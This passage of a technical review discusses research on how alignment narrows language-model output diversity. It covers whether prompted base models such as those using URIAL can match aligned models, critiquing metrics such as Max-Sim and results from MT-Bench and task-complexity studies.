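On the paper's own test set, which measures how strongly an answer implies the reference perspectives, the trained version of Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 out of 100. When prompted to give several perspectives, the original model scored 27.3 and the much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2. Part of the trained model's lead over GPT-5.4 is probably because the training and test perspectives both came from ChatGPT, so a model can do well by learning what kinds of perspective ChatGPT tends to list. On an adapted version of OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from people, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.337 to 0.428,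 while GPT-5.4 scored 0.441.

Fu and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to estimate the ratings of these answers rather than recruiting new participants. They followed a method that Poole-Dayan and colleagues had tested with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reported rank correlation of 0.88 between estimated and human scores makes the method look more reliable than it is, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues replaced the human ratings of only one model at a time. Seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. Ranking all eight models by their estimated scores gives a correlation of only about 0.26 with the human ranking. The gain for Qwen3-8B is large enough to be promising, but it needs to be confirmed with human ratings.

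### What a single answer cannot replace

Some requests have far too many good responses for any one answer to combine. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, studied three such requests: thinking of uses for a rope, naming ten words as different in meaning as possible, and writing a short piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. They compared large sets of model outputs with equally large sets of human responses, using an embedding model to place every text in a common space. A human response counted as covered if at least one model output was within a certain radius of it. The radius depended on how close the human responses were to each other.

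| Task | Average model coverage | Coverage by a second human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 0.352 | 0.889 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.386 | 0.894 |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 0.467 | 0.885 |

The models' outputs were mostly like something a person might write, but they clustered around the most typical human responses and missed proportionally more of the unusual ones. In the fan fiction, the models more often missed passages with characters from outside the Harry Potter books or with fragmentary sentences. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 increased coverage of the rope uses from 0.208 to 0.495, but more of the outputs fell outside the human range. The pooled outputs of all five models still did not match one human sample.

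The rope task bears most directly on the idea that alignment trades varied samples for broad answers. The prompt asked for a numbered list of distinct uses, so each answer already combined several ideas, and the models still covered only about 40% as much as people did. But Yang and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models and no base versions, so their results can't show how much of the shortfall comes from alignment. In the fan fiction comparison, some of the difference in style may also come from the kinds of text compared, since the human texts were excerpts that people had published for other fans, while the models wrote complete stories on request.

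Whether a broad answer can make up for a lack of variety depends on how people will use it. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* gives the example of a city considering more car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions and 20% want no change. A council member who asks a model for a briefing needs one answer that explains all three positions. A patient comparing treatments or a voter trying to understand a dispute also needs a broad answer, since each will probably read only one response.

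A researcher who uses a model to simulate the residents needs samples whose views split in the same proportions as the residents' views, so 100 copies of the council member's briefing would be useless. Fiction and brainstorming also need varied samples, though not in any exact proportion. A single list can give one person a range of story ideas, but if thousands of people ask for a finished story, each of them gets one sample, and including more ideas in each story won't make it different from everyone else's.

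## Prompting a base model to answer like an aligned one

Lake and colleagues also asked the reverse question, whether aligned models give answers that their base models can't. They concluded that aligned models don't, since suitable prompts drew similar answers from the base models. The prompts recover the aligned model's way of answering, but like alignment, they also reduce the variety between samples. On ConflictingQA, they raised Llama 2's Self-Sim, the average word overlap among its own samples, from 0.17 to between 0.23 and 0.26.

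### The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis and URIAL

The experiment tests the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. It holds that a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues had turned a pretrained model into a capable assistant with only 1,000 training examples, the LIMA dataset. A set that small could hardly contain everything the assistant explained, so most of that knowledge must have come from pretraining.

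If alignment only selects a format, a prompt might have the same effect. Lin and colleagues tested this in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) with a prompting method called URIAL. The prompt begins with rules about being helpful, honest and safe, followed by three questions with human-written answers. One answer refuses to help torture a friend who stole money, another advises a detective on lawful interrogation, and the last lists sources of renewable energy. A base model continues the text it is given, so after several good answers it is likely to produce another. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. On Lin and colleagues' own test, Mistral 7B scored 4.63 out of 5 with URIAL, while its official aligned version scored 4.44.

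Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt can consistently evoke a capacity, it is reasonable to say the model already has it. That is fair as long as the prompt doesn't supply the capacity itself, but their prompts supply more and more of it.

### From human examples to a summary of the answer

After URIAL, the next prompt kept its three questions but replaced the human answers with the aligned model's own. Another took its examples from the test set, choosing the three questions most similar to the new one, again with the aligned model's answers. The most revealing prompt went back to URIAL's questions and placed a summary before every answer. Its structure was

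[rules; u₁, s₁, f(u₁); u₂, s₂, f(u₂); u₃, s₃, f(u₃); x, s]

Here each u is an example question, f(u) is the aligned model's answer to it, and the s beside it is a summary of that answer. The new question is x, and the final s summarizes the aligned model's answer to x. The base model then writes its own answer to x. GPT-4 wrote each summary in two or three sentences, with instructions to include every important detail someone would need to write a similar answer from the summary alone.

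To score the imitation, Lake and colleagues took one aligned answer y and five base-model samples y₁ to y₅ for each question, and kept the closest match:

Max-Sim = max J(yᵢ, y), for i = 1 to 5

J is the Jaccard similarity of word stems, and the reported score is the average over all questions. The table gives the results on ConflictingQA. "Average" means the average similarity of all five samples to the aligned answer, except in the bottom row, where it is the aligned model's Self-Sim.

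| Prompt for the base model | Llama 2: Max-Sim | Llama 2: average | Llama 2: helpfulness | Mistral: Max-Sim | Mistral: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| URIAL, human answers | 0.24 | 0.20 | 4.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| URIAL, aligned model's answers | 0.26 | 0.22 | 4.29 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Similar questions, aligned model's answers | 0.27 | 0.23 | 4.41 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
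| Summary of the aligned answer | 0.31 | 0.25 | 4.38 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| *Aligned model itself* | – | 0.36 | 4.78 | – | 0.35 |

On LIMA-OE, Llama 2 reached a Max-Sim of 0.33 with the summary prompt, compared with a Self-Sim of 0.34 for Chat. Its helpfulness score was 4.60 with the summary and 4.74 with similar questions, while Chat scored 4.94.

GPT-4 also compared pairs of answers on 30 questions from each dataset. It scored each pair 0 if the answers had little in common, 1 if they matched in content but not format, and 2 if they matched in both. With the summary prompt, Llama 2's answers averaged 1.40 on ConflictingQA and 1.73 on LIMA-OE.

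The Mistral base model was version 0.1 and the aligned model was version 0.2, so the pair is not an exact before-and-after comparison. This mismatch probably made imitation harder, if it had any effect.

### What the match does and doesn't establish

Lake and colleagues say in their abstract that the best imitations are as similar to aligned answers as aligned answers are to each other. The figures in their text don't quite support this, because they compare a best-of-five score (Max-Sim) with an average over pairs (Self-Sim). If five samples have similarities of 0.21, 0.22, 0.25, 0.26 and 0.31 to the aligned answer, Max-Sim is 0.31, though the average is 0.25. Even two identical models would score higher on Max-Sim than on Self-Sim. When both scores are averages, the summary prompt reached 0.25 on ConflictingQA against Chat's 0.36, and Mistral reached 0.29 against 0.35.

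Lake and colleagues used the maximum because they expected even a well-prompted base model to behave in more ways than an aligned one, and wanted to know whether *some* of its samples came close. The best of five is a sensible measure for that purpose. Their histograms also allow the fairer comparison, since the top row plots the aligned model's similarity to itself as a maximum too. They describe the histograms as showing "substantial distributional overlap" between the aligned model and the best-prompted base model, which is a weaker claim than equality.

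On ConflictingQA, Llama 2 with URIAL had an average similarity of 0.20 to Llama 2 Chat. Mistral's aligned model, which a different company built from a different base model, had 0.21. Much of the overlap between URIAL's answers and Chat's may therefore come from answering the same question in the usual style of an assistant. The comparison is rough because URIAL's and Mistral's answers were both about half as long as Chat's, which lowers their scores.

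High overlap doesn't guarantee agreement either. When asked whether Pluto is a planet, Llama 2 with URIAL gave an answer that had a similarity of 0.34 to Chat's but wrongly said Pluto's gravity is too weak to keep it round. The summary prompt produced an answer with a similarity of 0.50 when the question was whether the entropy of the universe always increases. That answer said yes throughout, while Chat's contradicted itself.

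The larger problem is that the summary contains much of the answer's content. Expanding it into several paragraphs shows that a base model can write in the aligned model's style, but not that it would have chosen the same points. Without the summary, the choice of examples hardly mattered. Max-Sim was 0.27 whether Lake and colleagues used three random ConflictingQA questions, the three most similar to the new question, or examples chosen by comparing their answers with the aligned answer to the new question.

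The helpfulness scores are better evidence for the hypothesis. Examples without a summary raised Llama 2's score from 2.21 to 4.41, and adding the summary didn't raise it further. On LIMA-OE, GPT-4 rated those answers slightly more factual than Chat's, at 4.66 against 4.62. With three examples, a base model could evidently produce most of what GPT-4 considers a good answer without the summary, even if its wording and choice of points differed from Chat's.

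### Stock answers before alignment

A prompt that gets a base model to answer as helpfully as an aligned one may also make its answers more alike. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, tested this with metaphors for time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope. Their plain prompt introduced a metaphor about the topic and ended with words such as "time is" for the base model to complete. A second version added an assistant's opening, "Sure! Happy to help." They sampled 100 metaphors per topic from each of three base models, at a temperature of 1.

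With the plain prompt, the models compared time to many things, including a rubber band and a worm. After the assistant's opening, 87% of Llama 3.1 8B's metaphors called time a river, while 85% of Olmo 3 7B's and 76% of Qwen3 8B's called it a thief. Time was the extreme case; across all five topics and three models, the median share of the most common image was 34%. Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, had a share of only 16%.

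To see what fine-tuning adds, Fortier and colleagues then trained Llama 3.1 8B on 950 LIMA examples plus 30 metaphors about other topics, which taught the format without suggesting images for the five topics. For most of the five, one image was still clearly the most common, such as a river for time and a map for language. In further runs, they added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. The added image appeared in 48% to 92% of new metaphors when it was already the model's most common one for that topic, but in only 1% to 12% when it was the sixth most common. The model did not learn to use implausible food images, such as time as a sandwich, from a single example.

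However, five to seven copies of the sandwich metaphor were enough to teach it, so Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it is too strong. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that fine-tuning strengthens existing preferences far more easily than it adds new ones.

This fits the view that alignment selects behavior the base model already has. It also suggests that some of the sameness is already in the base model and appears when a prompt sounds like an assistant. The base model can also produce varied answers. When three well-worn metaphors preceded the request, Llama 3.1 called time a river or a thief in 99% of its answers. After three coherent but less conventional metaphors, the share fell to 29%, and the other answers used 26 different images. Karouzos and colleagues found that the timing of the loss depends on the training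 data, which is compatible with this view. The data could affect how much a model's answers narrow, while pretraining affects which answers remain.

Some of the latent sameness may have come from earlier assistants. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge because its pretraining data contained more assistant-like text, but they did not examine any model's pretraining data. They also tested base models only on metaphors, and those results may not carry over to opinions. Whether an assistant's opening would narrow a base model's positions on controversial questions remains open.

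Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found a similar effect of a few words on longer texts. They measured a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

B = exp(H/N)

H is the entropy of the whole output and N is its length in tokens. A branching factor of 12 means the next token is as uncertain as a choice among 12 equally likely tokens. Alignment typically made the branching factor 2 to 5 times smaller, and at the start of an answer it sometimes fell from 12 to 1.2.

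Yang, Li and Holtzman then had the base version of Llama 3 70B write answers, but let a much smaller aligned model supply a word wherever the base model's first choice had a low probability. Most of these words came early in the answer, and the branching factor dropped quickly. They infer that the base model could already produce predictable text and only needed steering toward it. The experiment can't fully separate the two models' effects, because the aligned model intervened exactly where the base model was undecided. Wang and colleagues got more variety when they took words from the base model at such points.

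### Where prompting falls short

Lin and colleagues' favorable result for URIAL did not carry over well to another test. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, in which a model answers a question and a follow-up, and GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: aligned | Follow-up: URIAL | Follow-up: aligned |
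|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

Follow-ups were the main weakness, partly because URIAL's examples contain only single exchanges. When Zhao and colleagues extended each example to two exchanges, Llama 3.1's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still well below the aligned model's 7.73. Adding more examples improved first answers, but with no clear gain beyond about 30. Three extra examples raised Llama 3.1's first-answer score to 7.81, but that score overstates how well the method works, because Zhao and colleagues chose the examples for their effect on MT-Bench, the same benchmark they tested on.

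Fine-tuning made better use of more data than prompting did, and kept improving as Zhao and colleagues increased the training set to 4,000 examples. It also improved answers to follow-up questions, even though every training example was a single exchange. A prompt is therefore not a full substitute for training, at least in conversation. Lake and colleagues tested only single answers, so they would have missed this weakness. They suggest using in-context alignment to personalize models, which would be a form of steerable pluralism (taking on a given perspective when asked), but they did not test that.

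Other results from Zhao and colleagues support the idea that examples mainly convey style. Llama 3.1 scored 6.95 with URIAL's full examples and 6.83 with only their answers. Pairing each example question with an answer to a different type of question lowered the score to 3.73. Without any examples, the model scored 6.25 at temperature 0 with a repetition penalty.

The hypothesis is hard to test because "knowledge" and "format" are vague. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. The complexity of a task T at performance δ, given a model with weights θ, is the length of the shortest program that uses the model to reach that performance:

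C(T_δ | θ) = min {length(P) : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ}

The program includes any prompt, training data or new weights it needs, in compressed form. The hypothesis is then that many difficult tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so every estimate is an upper limit.

Some programs were very short. One of about 545 bytes brought the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. But prompts, including URIAL, generally raised scores only modestly, and the best scores required training data or new weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed about 625 kilobytes to bring the pretrained Olmo 3 7B to its best score on GSM8K, and about 3 megabytes on IFEval, the test of checkable instructions. After post-training, programs longer than roughly a kilobyte made little further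 difference. Some of that reduction may have occurred because post-training included training data for both tests.

Counted this way, URIAL in Lake and colleagues' experiment is a short program because it uses the same three examples for every question. The summary prompt needs a new summary for each question, and getting one requires running the aligned model, so it does not count as short.

Post-training also raised the best scores. The highest GSM8K score for SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, was 58.4% from the pretrained version, even with programs of several gigabytes, and 82.8% from the post-trained version. Post-training may have added new ability, or the pretrained model may already have had ability that the programs failed to bring out. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that knowing the training method isn't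 enough to tell which happened. Good enough demonstrations can teach a model behavior it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning that keeps a model close to its starting point may only make existing behavior more common. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) somewhat favors the hypothesis because it found that instruction-tuned models and base models prompted with examples have similar limits on the tasks they can solve.

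Evidence from inside the models is mixed as well. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares how base and post-trained models process a text and then answer a question about it. Probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, generally worked on both versions when applied to the text. From the middle layers onward, swapping the text's internal states between versions did not change the model's judgment. Both results support the hypothesis. But post-training also changed early layers and how the models used the text when processing the question. In Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 Think, less of the relevant information reached the point where the model gives its answer.
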